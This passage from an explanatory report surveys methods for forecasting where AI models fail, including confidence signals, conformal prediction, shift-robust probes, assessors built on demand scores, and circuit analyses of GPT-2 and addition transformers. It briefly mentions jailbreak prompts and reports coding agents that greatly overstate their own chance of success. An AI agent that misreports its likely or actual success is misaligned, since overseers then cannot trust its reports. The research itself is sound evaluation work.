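A model may also have learned something false. The carry adder gives the same wrong answer to a long-carry sum every time, so its semantic entropy is zero. An ensemble may not help if all its members learned the same mistake from the same data. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that mainstream uncertainty methods for language models measure only how stable an answer is, so they miss stable errors. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), a signal that shows when a model has settled on an answer also appeared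 before wrong answers. In eight such cases, the model settled on its wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before giving it.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models commit early to a wrong path in their written reasoning. At each token they measured how undecided the model was, for example by the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely choices. They trained a simple classifier to predict a wrong final answer from the first 128 tokens, from longer openings, and from the whole response. If some opening predicted failure better than the whole response, they called the failures committed, because the model had apparently settled on a wrong path and the later tokens only added noise. If the whole response predicted failure best, they called the failures persistent uncertainty. They classified 14 of 23 combinations of model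 and question set as committed and the other nine as persistent uncertainty.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All 14 committed combinations count as successes, but they were classed as committed because the opening outperformed the whole response. The pooled gain from using the opening was only 0.013 in area under the precision-recall curve, and in most of the 14 the gain was too small to rule out chance. The categories also describe a model on a whole question set, so a user can't tell from them whether a particular answer is a committed error.

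If a model repeats a committed error in every sample, repeated sampling will make it look reliable. Thoria and colleagues tested this with 15 answers per question from three models. Agreement among the answers predicted failures with a precision-recall area of about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the token-level signals. Agreement also far outperformed those signals on the model whose failures they had classified as committed, so many of that model's wrong answers must have varied between samples. Adding the token-level signals to agreement raised the area by 0.026 to 0.045, but no single gain was clearly distinguishable from chance.

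### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a confidence score to produce a set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate is called coverage.

Suppose an analyst has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers, none of which were used in training. For each question, the analyst computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, then takes the 90th smallest score, q. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option whose score, computed the same way, is at most q. If q is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives four options probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two.

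The promise rests on the assumption that the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally probable. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, for n calibration examples and a tolerated error rate α, q is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, and the prediction set C(x) satisfies

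$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The model does not have to be accurate or well calibrated. A poor model simply gets large sets, which are less useful.

Coverage is an average over all inputs. For the carry adder, a set containing only its own answer has 99% coverage on the original test, but 0% on sums with long carries. In the bookkeeping job, where 30% of sums have long carries, coverage falls to 70% because the job's sums are not exchangeable with those in the original test. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its method's guarantee no longer holds when the data shift between calibration and test. Conformal prediction is therefore closer to a frequency forecast than to a proof that a region contains no failures.

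### Evidence under distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers' uncertainty estimates on test photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion became stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on images close to the originals, but its calibration error rose significantly with stronger distortion. Ensembles of ten networks were the most robust to distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion.

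Jaeger and colleagues later compared methods from four research fields that had been using different tests. They measured the error rate among the inputs a user would keep, averaged over all confidence thresholds. No method from the literature beat the largest softmax probability across the full range of shifts. They also found that rounding can make this baseline look worse than it is, because computers round probabilities extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among the most confident answers. On one collection of small photographs, more precise arithmetic raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

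Some of the methods were designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A common one measures how far an input's activations h are from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ their covariance. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training data vary little. But an unfamiliar input is not necessarily a failure. A network may recognize an ape of a species missing from its training data and misclassify a familiar one. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, the distance method did slightly better than softmax confidence when a network trained on house numbers received photographs of unrelated objects, with an average error rate of 4.9% compared with 5.3%. On shifted wildlife photographs it did much worse, at 17.0% compared with 7.1%.

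*At the Edge of Understanding* uses a sparse autoencoder to measure how unfamiliar a prompt is to a language model. Prompts with typos and prompts written to get around safety training activated more irrelevant concepts inside the model than ordinary prompts did. This measure can show that a prompt is unusual, but it can't by itself show that the answer will be wrong.

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes on language models and tested them under increasing shift. A score of 1 means a probe ranked answers perfectly by quality, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The table shows results for a simple probe on the activations of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

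| Method and length of answers | Test data from the training source | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained on one dataset from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, short answers | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Answer probability, short answers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe, long answers | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Answer probability, long answers | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Answer probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every column. On short answers, only one of the 11 trained methods beat it in any shifted setting, and only by 0.02. On long answers, most methods were close to chance once the data changed. Probes trained on the new data could still use the information in the activations, so the information was still there, but its relation to correctness had changed. A probe on the last layer scored 0.54 on familiar short answers, not far below the middle-layer probe,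 but only 0.26 after the mildest shift. An in-distribution test would have given little warning of this difference.

Stacey and colleagues used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They found that averaging activations over the response was more robust than using its last token, which supports Gnosis's use of the whole response. They did not test Gnosis, so we don't know whether it would still work under their larger shifts.

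### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital may have thousands of new scans but no diagnoses to check a model against. Some methods use unlabelled inputs like these to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole dataset, which gives a forecast of how often the model will fail.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model gets 90% of a labelled dataset right. The analyst finds the confidence threshold that 10% of these inputs fall below, then counts the share of new, unlabelled inputs that fall below it. If that share is 24%, the estimated accuracy is 76%. The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong, because only their share needs to match the error rate.

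On new photographs of the same 1,000 categories as the training data, Garg and colleagues' estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. The model's average confidence was off by 6.0 points, even after temperature scaling. Garg and colleagues' method did much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds of object, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points on four such datasets.

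Agreement between models offers another estimate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared large groups of image networks on familiar and shifted data. On many datasets, a network's shifted accuracy followed a straight line when plotted against its familiar accuracy, after a rescaling:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

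Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Finding a and b this way requires labels for the shifted data. The share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer followed almost the same line, and it can be measured without labels. On satellite images, a was 0.954 for agreement and 0.952 for accuracy, while b was −0.121 for agreement and −0.163 for accuracy. For a network with 60% accuracy on familiar data, the agreement line gives 54.8% accuracy on the shifted data, and the accuracy line gives 53.1%.

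Baek and colleagues' estimates were within about two percentage points on average where the linear relationship held. It did not hold for images of cancer tissue from different hospitals or for wildlife photographs. In both cases the networks' agreement did not follow a line either, so the analyst could tell without labels that the estimate was unreliable.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every shift. Suppose a model diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. In the original data, 20% of patients have a fever, and 90% of these have flu. Of the patients without a fever, 5% have flu. The model is therefore right 94% of the time. At a new clinic, half the patients have a fever, and 5% of those without one still have flu. If fever indicates flu as often as before, accuracy is 92.5%. If the extra fevers come from a different illness, accuracy is only 65.5%. The symptoms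 and the model's answers are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these and the old data must give the same estimate for both, and it can be right only by assuming something about the shift.

Researchers usually assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same under distribution shift, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates based only on the tested model's outputs become less reliable under shift, and adds evidence from a second, more general model. This can help if the second model has learned something the first has not, but the estimate still depends on an assumption.

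### From risky inputs to failure regions

All these methods need inputs to score. They can sort a hospital's scans by risk or estimate how many the model will misread, but they don't identify in advance which kinds of scan it will misread. An analyst could run the model on a large unlabelled collection, look for groups of inputs with low confidence, and predict that the model will fail on new members of those groups. However, this search would miss every group on which the model is confidently wrong.

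## Predicting success from the question alone

When a model is confidently wrong, its own probabilities don't reveal the error, but its past results may show a pattern. An assessor is a second model that learns this pattern from features of the questions, and sometimes from information about the first model, to estimate the first model's chance of success on a new question. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) distinguishes assessors from verifiers, which check a finished output. Because an assessor works before the first model runs, a company can use the assessor to decline a request or send it to a stronger model without first paying for a bad answer.

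Repeated sampling can't expose the carry adder's errors, but an assessor trained on a few thousand of the adder's marked sums, with the length of the longest carry as a feature, would soon learn to predict which sums the adder gets wrong. The result depends heavily on the features, and an assessor given only the first digit of each number could learn almost nothing.

An assessor can predict any measure of quality, such as the size of an error or the toxicity of a reply. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that training it directly on the measure of interest is not always best. In their tests on numerical predictions, they often got better forecasts of squared error by training assessors on a version of the error that levels off for very large mistakes, then converting the forecasts to squared error. When assessors train directly on squared error, a few huge errors, which may be mostly bad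 luck, dominate the training.

### Scoring what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in Nature in April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe every question by how much it demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover language and thinking, five cover knowledge, and two cover other things that make a question hard. Each scale has a rubric that defines levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to answer a question at level l, so level 3 means one in 100. Zhou and colleagues set the levels by judgement, and *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the co-authors, lists better calibration against human populations as future work.

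GPT-4o, a language model, scores each question on each scale. It receives the rubric and the question, reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. It doesn't have to answer the question, which keeps the cost down. To check the scores, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75.

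One of the paper's examples is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. It received these scores:

| Group | Scales and scores |
|---|---|
| Language and thinking | Attention 2, verbal comprehension 3, verbal expression 1, abstraction 0, identifying relevant information 2, critical thinking 2, knowing the limits of one's knowledge 1, modelling other minds 0, logical reasoning 3, quantitative reasoning 2, spatial reasoning 0 |
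| Knowledge | Applied sciences 5, everyday knowledge 0, formal sciences 2, natural sciences 4, social sciences 0 |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality 3, volume 2 |

Atypicality measures how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or online, where a model could have memorized it. Volume grows with the time a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy sums have more volume than one and offer more chances to make a mistake, but they require no more skill. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

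### Drawing an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and put them to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they grouped the questions by their level on that scale. They kept a question in its group only if it scored no higher on any other scale. The medical calculation therefore counts towards the curve for applied sciences, at level 5, and towards no other curve. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level:

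$$P(\text{success at level } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(l-a)}}$$

Here k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and answered 62% of the questions in that curve correctly. If someone copied the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times each, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Ability, unlike a failure rate, does not depend on how many questions of each level the test contains.

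A profile forecasts where a model will fail. The profile for Llama-3.1-405B implies that the model will fail more than half of new questions whose main demand is level-5 knowledge of natural sciences. This forecast can be made before any such questions are written. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests make very different demands.

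The curve gives a rough prediction for a specific question. If a model has an ability of 4.3 in applied sciences and its curve has a steepness of 1, its chance of success on the medical calculation is $1/(1+e^{0.7})$, or 33%. This estimate uses only the question's largest demand. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on each model's results. Each tree sorts a question through a series of tests, such as whether its demand for applied sciences is above 4 and then whether its volume is above 1, until the question falls into a small group of similar past questions. The tree's forecast is the share of that group the model answered correctly, and the forest averages the forecasts of all its trees.

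### How well the demand scores predict

Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with two others that use the question's text. One is also a random forest, but its input is the average of the question's word embeddings. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained further to predict success. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, with the calibration error in brackets.

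| Test questions | Demand scores | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.84 (0.011) | 0.81 (0.032) | 0.84 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.022) | 0.74 (0.047) | 0.79 (0.075) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.037) | 0.48 (0.114) | 0.69 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand scores ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned language model did. But the predictor that used them was better calibrated, and training it took about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. The demand scores had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar questions, though the lead was small on new tasks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes the gain in AUROC as modest and puts more emphasis on calibration. It suggests that the most accurate predictor would combine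 the two approaches by giving a fine-tuned language model the demand scores as well as the text.

Word embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks. They mainly capture a question's topic, and a topic that was easy in the old benchmarks may be hard in the new one. The test design may also have contributed, because leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the remaining training data. An assessor that has learned little beyond that average will predict the highest success rate on the benchmark where the model does worst.

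The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early reasoning model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of hard questions, because the best models still answered many level-5 questions correctly. The shortage has probably grown, since o1 dates from 2024 and newer models have mastered much harder tests. The paper proposes a second set of rubrics to divide the questions now at level 5 into levels 5 to 10.

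The questions were also cleaner than most real requests. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and removed any that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, or on which two automatic graders disagreed. The scales don't yet cover planning or carrying out long tasks, so the results provide little evidence about agents.

Microsoft reports that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure may be AUROC rather than the share of correct forecasts, because the paper reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks. The two measures can differ. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

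### Borrowing from the failures of other models

An assessor built for one model needs thousands of that model's marked answers, and developers release new models all the time. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to replace most of these answers with the results of older models. They trained a single assessor on many models. Its inputs are a model's successes and failures on 100 reference questions and, usually, the new question's similarity to each of the 100. The forecast should drop if the model failed the reference questions most similar to the new question. To use the assessor on a new model, a developer only has to run that model on the reference questions.

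Pacchiardi and colleagues made the test hard by choosing new models unlike the old ones. In one collection of 37,529 reasoning questions, the assessor learned from older OpenAI models and then predicted the results of four versions of GPT-4. In a smaller collection, it learned from other companies' models and then predicted the results of models from Anthropic and Meta. On familiar kinds of question, it predicted nearly as well as assessors built for each model. On the larger collection, each of those assessors needed its model's answers to 26,270 questions. Picking the 100 questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

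The assessor was less successful when whole types of question, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, were missing from the training data. In four of seven such tests, it did worse than at least one simpler method that did not use either the older models or the new model's 100 results. On some types, even assessors built for a single model did poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that text embeddings may not capture what makes a question hard, or that models' failures on unfamiliar questions may be inherently hard to predict. Later results with demand scores favour the first explanation, at least in part.

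The PredictaBoard benchmark measures what share of questions a model can keep at a tolerable error rate. It scores each model together with the assessor that predicts its performance, which can reverse the usual ranking of models. Suppose the limit is 5% errors. A model that is right 90% of the time can't meet the limit if its assessor rejects questions at random, because the error rate stays at 10%. A model that is right 80% of the time might keep 70% of its questions within the limit if its assessor detects most of the failures. The second pair could be the better choice for a hospital.

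### What a model reveals when it reads the question

Some predictors work after the model has read the question but before it answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added a small output to a language model and trained that output to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer. Larger models made better estimates, but as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note, the estimates did not generalize well to unfamiliar data.

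*No Answer Needed* (2025) uses a simpler probe. It takes a model's activations after the last word of the question and looks for a single direction that separates questions the model will answer correctly from those it will get wrong. A probe trained on trivia questions also worked on other tests of factual knowledge, where it outperformed the model's stated confidence, but it did not work well on mathematics. This makes sense if the activations show whether the model recognizes a fact, because a mathematical answer depends on many steps the model has not yet taken.

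*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* converts the probability p that a model gives to each word of the question into a surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. The method combines surprisal with measures of how spread out the model's predictions were before each word and how much each word helped it predict the next. A small classifier then estimates the risk of failure from these numbers. The idea is that a model will predict the words of an idiom poorly before it misinterprets the idiom.

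The paper tests this on idioms, metaphors and metonymy, such as "Washington" for the US government. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. A simple baseline is to flag every sentence, which catches all failures and has an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the model's failure rate. The table shows the results for telling figurative from literal uses of idioms.

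| Model | Failure rate | Best F1 with the simple probability baselines | Best F1 with the new method | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 76 | 80 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 23 | 50 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 6 | 43 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.3% | 0 | 28 | 28 |

The method beats the paper's baselines by a wide margin on the three larger models, but mostly because those baselines flagged almost nothing. Compared with flagging everything, it is clearly better only on the smallest model. Its best scores on the larger models also come from using labels that mark where the idiom is, which a user's question would not have.

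### Asking a model to forecast its own success

A developer can also ask a model to estimate its chance of success before it starts a task. Unlike the stated confidence in the previous section, this estimate is made when the model has no answer to judge. These estimates matter most for agents, which may work for hours or do damage before they fail.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. When the researchers let models see how their earlier attempts had turned out, including their failures,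 some but not all lowered their forecasts of success and made better decisions about which tasks to accept.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after their work. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. An agent that reviews its own failed solution may accept the same faulty reasoning that produced it.

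A separate assessor may predict a model's success better than the model itself does. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, in which assessors predicted success more accurately than the models' own confidence did.

### How well people foresee errors

People usually decide what to use a model for without an assessor, by guessing from what they have seen it do. A colleague who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add two fractions, but the same kind of inference is unreliable for language models, because what is hard for a model can differ from what is hard for a person.

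Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 human guesses about whether a model would answer a question correctly. Before each guess, participants saw whether the model had answered a different question correctly. The guesses covered 79 kinds of task and followed consistent patterns that the researchers could predict. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. A correct answer to one question made people trust the model on others that it then got wrong.

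In an online game by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, players estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer each question correctly. The players did only slightly better than chance, according to Zhou and colleagues. The questions may have been picked for their surprising results, so the game probably understates how well people would predict GPT-4's success on everyday requests.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), an earlier Nature paper also led by Lexin Zhou, compared human judgements of difficulty with the results of several families of models. The tasks included addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. Models failed more often on questions that people found harder, so human judgement was of some use in ranking questions by the risk of failure. But the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. Older models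 often avoided hard questions, which at least alerted the user. Larger models with more training in following instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead, and people who checked these answers often accepted them.

These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models fail less often, so a person who always expects success will be right more often. On Zhou and colleagues' questions, that person would have been right 41% of the time about GPT-3.5 and 84% of the time about o1, but would have foreseen none of either model's failures. The remaining failures may also be harder to foresee. Even the demand-based assessor ranked o1's failures on new benchmarks less accurately than GPT-4o's. Most people would also not expect models that can solve advanced mathematics problems to make the close carry errors that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 make.

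### Deriving failures from the training objective

All the assessors above learn from past failures. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead asked what errors to expect from a system given how it was trained. A language model first learns to predict the next token of internet text, and predicting well requires relying on what is common. The model may still rely on it in tasks with only one correct answer, where how common that answer is should not matter.

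Bayes' rule shows how this could cause errors. For an input x and a possible answer y,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

P(y), how common the answer is, makes no difference if the model works out the relation between x and y exactly, because the first factor is then zero for every wrong answer. But if the model works out the relation only roughly, several answers remain possible and the common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted lower accuracy for rare answers, rare tasks and rare inputs.

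They tested this on 11 tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message says, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

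These location forecasts come from a theory of training rather than a list of observed errors, so an analyst could make them before the model has answered any questions. The theory implies only that unlikely messages will be harder to decode than likely ones, not how much harder. The figures of 51% and 13% had to come from running the model.

Reasoning models are a harder test of the theory because they receive further training that rewards correct answers. In a 2024 follow-up study, McCoy and colleagues ran an early version of o1 on the same kinds of task. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote more reasoning for the unlikely ones. The theory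 correctly predicted which messages would be riskier for o1, but GPT-4's 13% accuracy on unlikely messages would have been a poor forecast of how often o1 would decode them.

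## Deriving failing inputs from a circuit

A circuit describes what one trained network computes, so it can support more specific forecasts than a theory of training. Suppose an engineer who has never seen the carry adder make a mistake examines its program and finds that it can pass a 1 from column to column at most three times in a row. She can deduce that it will get 9,999 + 1 wrong, because that sum needs four carries in a row, and then run the sum to check. To do the same for a neural network, a researcher works out the algorithm that its components carry out, finds a case the algorithm handles wrongly, writes an input of that kind, and runs it. The first step is the hardest, because training produces the algorithm without anyone writing it down.

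### How researchers find a circuit

One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model completes sentences of a certain type. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the recipient, and the likely wrong answer is John, the giver. They measured success by the logit difference, the recipient's logit minus the giver's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the recipient had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

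The researchers used a technique called patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the network on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, which has no single right answer. Then they reran the normal sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the altered version. If the logit difference fell, that head had been carrying information the task needs. Their variant, path patching, replaces the output only along chosen routes, such as the direct one from a head to the final answer. They first looked for heads that directly affect the answer, then for heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.

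This search led to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has already appeared. Others use this signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies into the answer the name that still receives attention. Wang and colleagues summarized the algorithm in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur more than once, and output the remaining name.

They checked the circuit by ablating every head outside it, replacing those heads' activations with averages over the altered sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. But when they ablated all three main copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Someone relying on that test alone would have wrongly concluded that the copying heads hardly matter.

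Attribution is a newer alternative to testing heads one by one. It estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the model's output on one prompt, and shows the contributions as a graph from the input to the output.

### Sentences that repeat both names

The three-step algorithm fails when both names occur twice, because the second step removes both and leaves no answer. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote passages with an extra sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over his gift. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

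Wang and colleagues made this deduction before testing it, and it correctly identified a riskier kind of input. It did not predict how often the model would fail, since a network that had no answer and had to guess between two names would be wrong half the time. They report only this one kind of distractor, so there are no failed deductions to compare with the success. They also acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

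In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 prompts containing the recipient's name twice and 200 containing it three times, then ran the full network and the isolated circuit on them. The last two columns give average logit differences, where a positive number means the right name had the higher logit on average.

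| Times the recipient's name appears | What the three-step algorithm implies | Isolated circuit | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Right name | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Twice | No name left | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| Three times | Wrong name, if the most repeated name is removed | 3.17 | 1.23 |

Nainani and colleagues report that the full network succeeds about 89% of the time with two mentions. This figure may not be a count of right answers, because it matches the probability that a logit difference of 2.12 implies for a choice between the two names. Either way, the network usually succeeds where the algorithm has no answer.

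The isolated circuit does better than the full network because researchers isolate it by ablating every path that did not matter on the original sentences. The only remaining path into the heads that detect repetition starts at the giver's second mention. In the new sentences the recipient's name is repeated too, but the ablation blocks that information, so the circuit always suppresses the giver and gets the answer right. An analyst would therefore have predicted too many failures by reasoning from the three-step algorithm and too few by running the isolated circuit.

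Nobody could have deduced another, much larger weakness from the circuit, because its three-step algorithm takes no account of which object changes hands. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the same type, using eight different objects. The network failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). In four more sets of sentences, the failure rate for keys was at least 75%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi noticed the pattern only while analysing their results. They used a stricter standard than Wang and colleagues, requiring the network's first word to be the right name. Continuing with "the" counted as a failure even if the network still ranked Mary above John.

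A feature associated with cryptographic keys was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, which suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was disrupting the task. The researchers then deduced that removing the feature would restore the right answers, but when they removed it, accuracy on the keys sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

### Carries that run too far

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to choose the first digits before it has written the later ones, although a carry from the far right can change them. Ablation and attention patterns suggested that its three heads look at three neighbouring columns: the one it is answering and the two to its right. If $s_i$ is the sum of the two digits in column i, counted from the right, the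 algorithm writes

$$a_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if $s_{i-1} \ge 10$, or if $s_{i-1} = 9$ and $s_{i-2} \ge 10$, and 0 otherwise.

This rule handles 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column that adds up to 9, but not 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two. To write the thousands digit, the algorithm checks the hundreds and the tens. Both add up to 9, so it writes 0 without checking the units. The other digits come out right, so the answer is 0000 instead of 1000. The failure region therefore contains every sum in which a carry has to pass through two or more consecutive columns that add up to 9.

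Quirke and Barez state that analysis predicted this failure and experiments confirmed it, but their detailed account makes the order less clear. Before describing the circuit, they sort the training questions by the kind of carrying involved and report high loss, meaning poor predictions, on long carries in the training graphs. The categories came from the arithmetic of carrying, which anyone can study without examining the network's internals. They had also added more long carries to the training data because such sums are rare. The circuit explains the failure well but may not have revealed it. A second network, with a different random start and answer format, had the same weakness, which is better evidence that the explanation applies beyond the original network. The paper doesn't give an error rate for long carries.

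A small mistake in describing the algorithm can change which inputs are predicted to fail. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes the earlier network as using only the column being answered and its neighbour. It reports that the network gives 0901 for 555 + 446, which matches this two-column rule, whereas the three-column rule would give 0001. Both answers are wrong, since the sum is 1001, but the two-column rule would also fail on 45 + 55, a type of sum on which the original paper reported low loss.

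In the later paper, the researchers found failures before they found the circuit. Their first networks failed on long carries, so they trained new ones on more of them, then worked out an algorithm from the networks that succeeded. Of 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The new algorithm is correct for sums of any length, but a network that implements it can still fail if parts outside the circuit affect its answers. The researchers tested this in one five-digit network by ablating everything outside the circuit, and it kept 94% of its accuracy under one form of ablation and 62% under a harsher one. A proof that this network never fails would therefore have to cover the parts outside the circuit too.

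### A visual illusion for a language model

The clearest case of a failure deduced in advance comes from a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take it to 51, so the right output is a line break. The model has to compute this from tokens, which don't come labelled with their length.

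An attribution graph showed the main steps. The model estimates how many characters the current line contains and how wide earlier lines were, compares the two to estimate the remaining space, and checks whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved in counting attend from one line break to the previous one.

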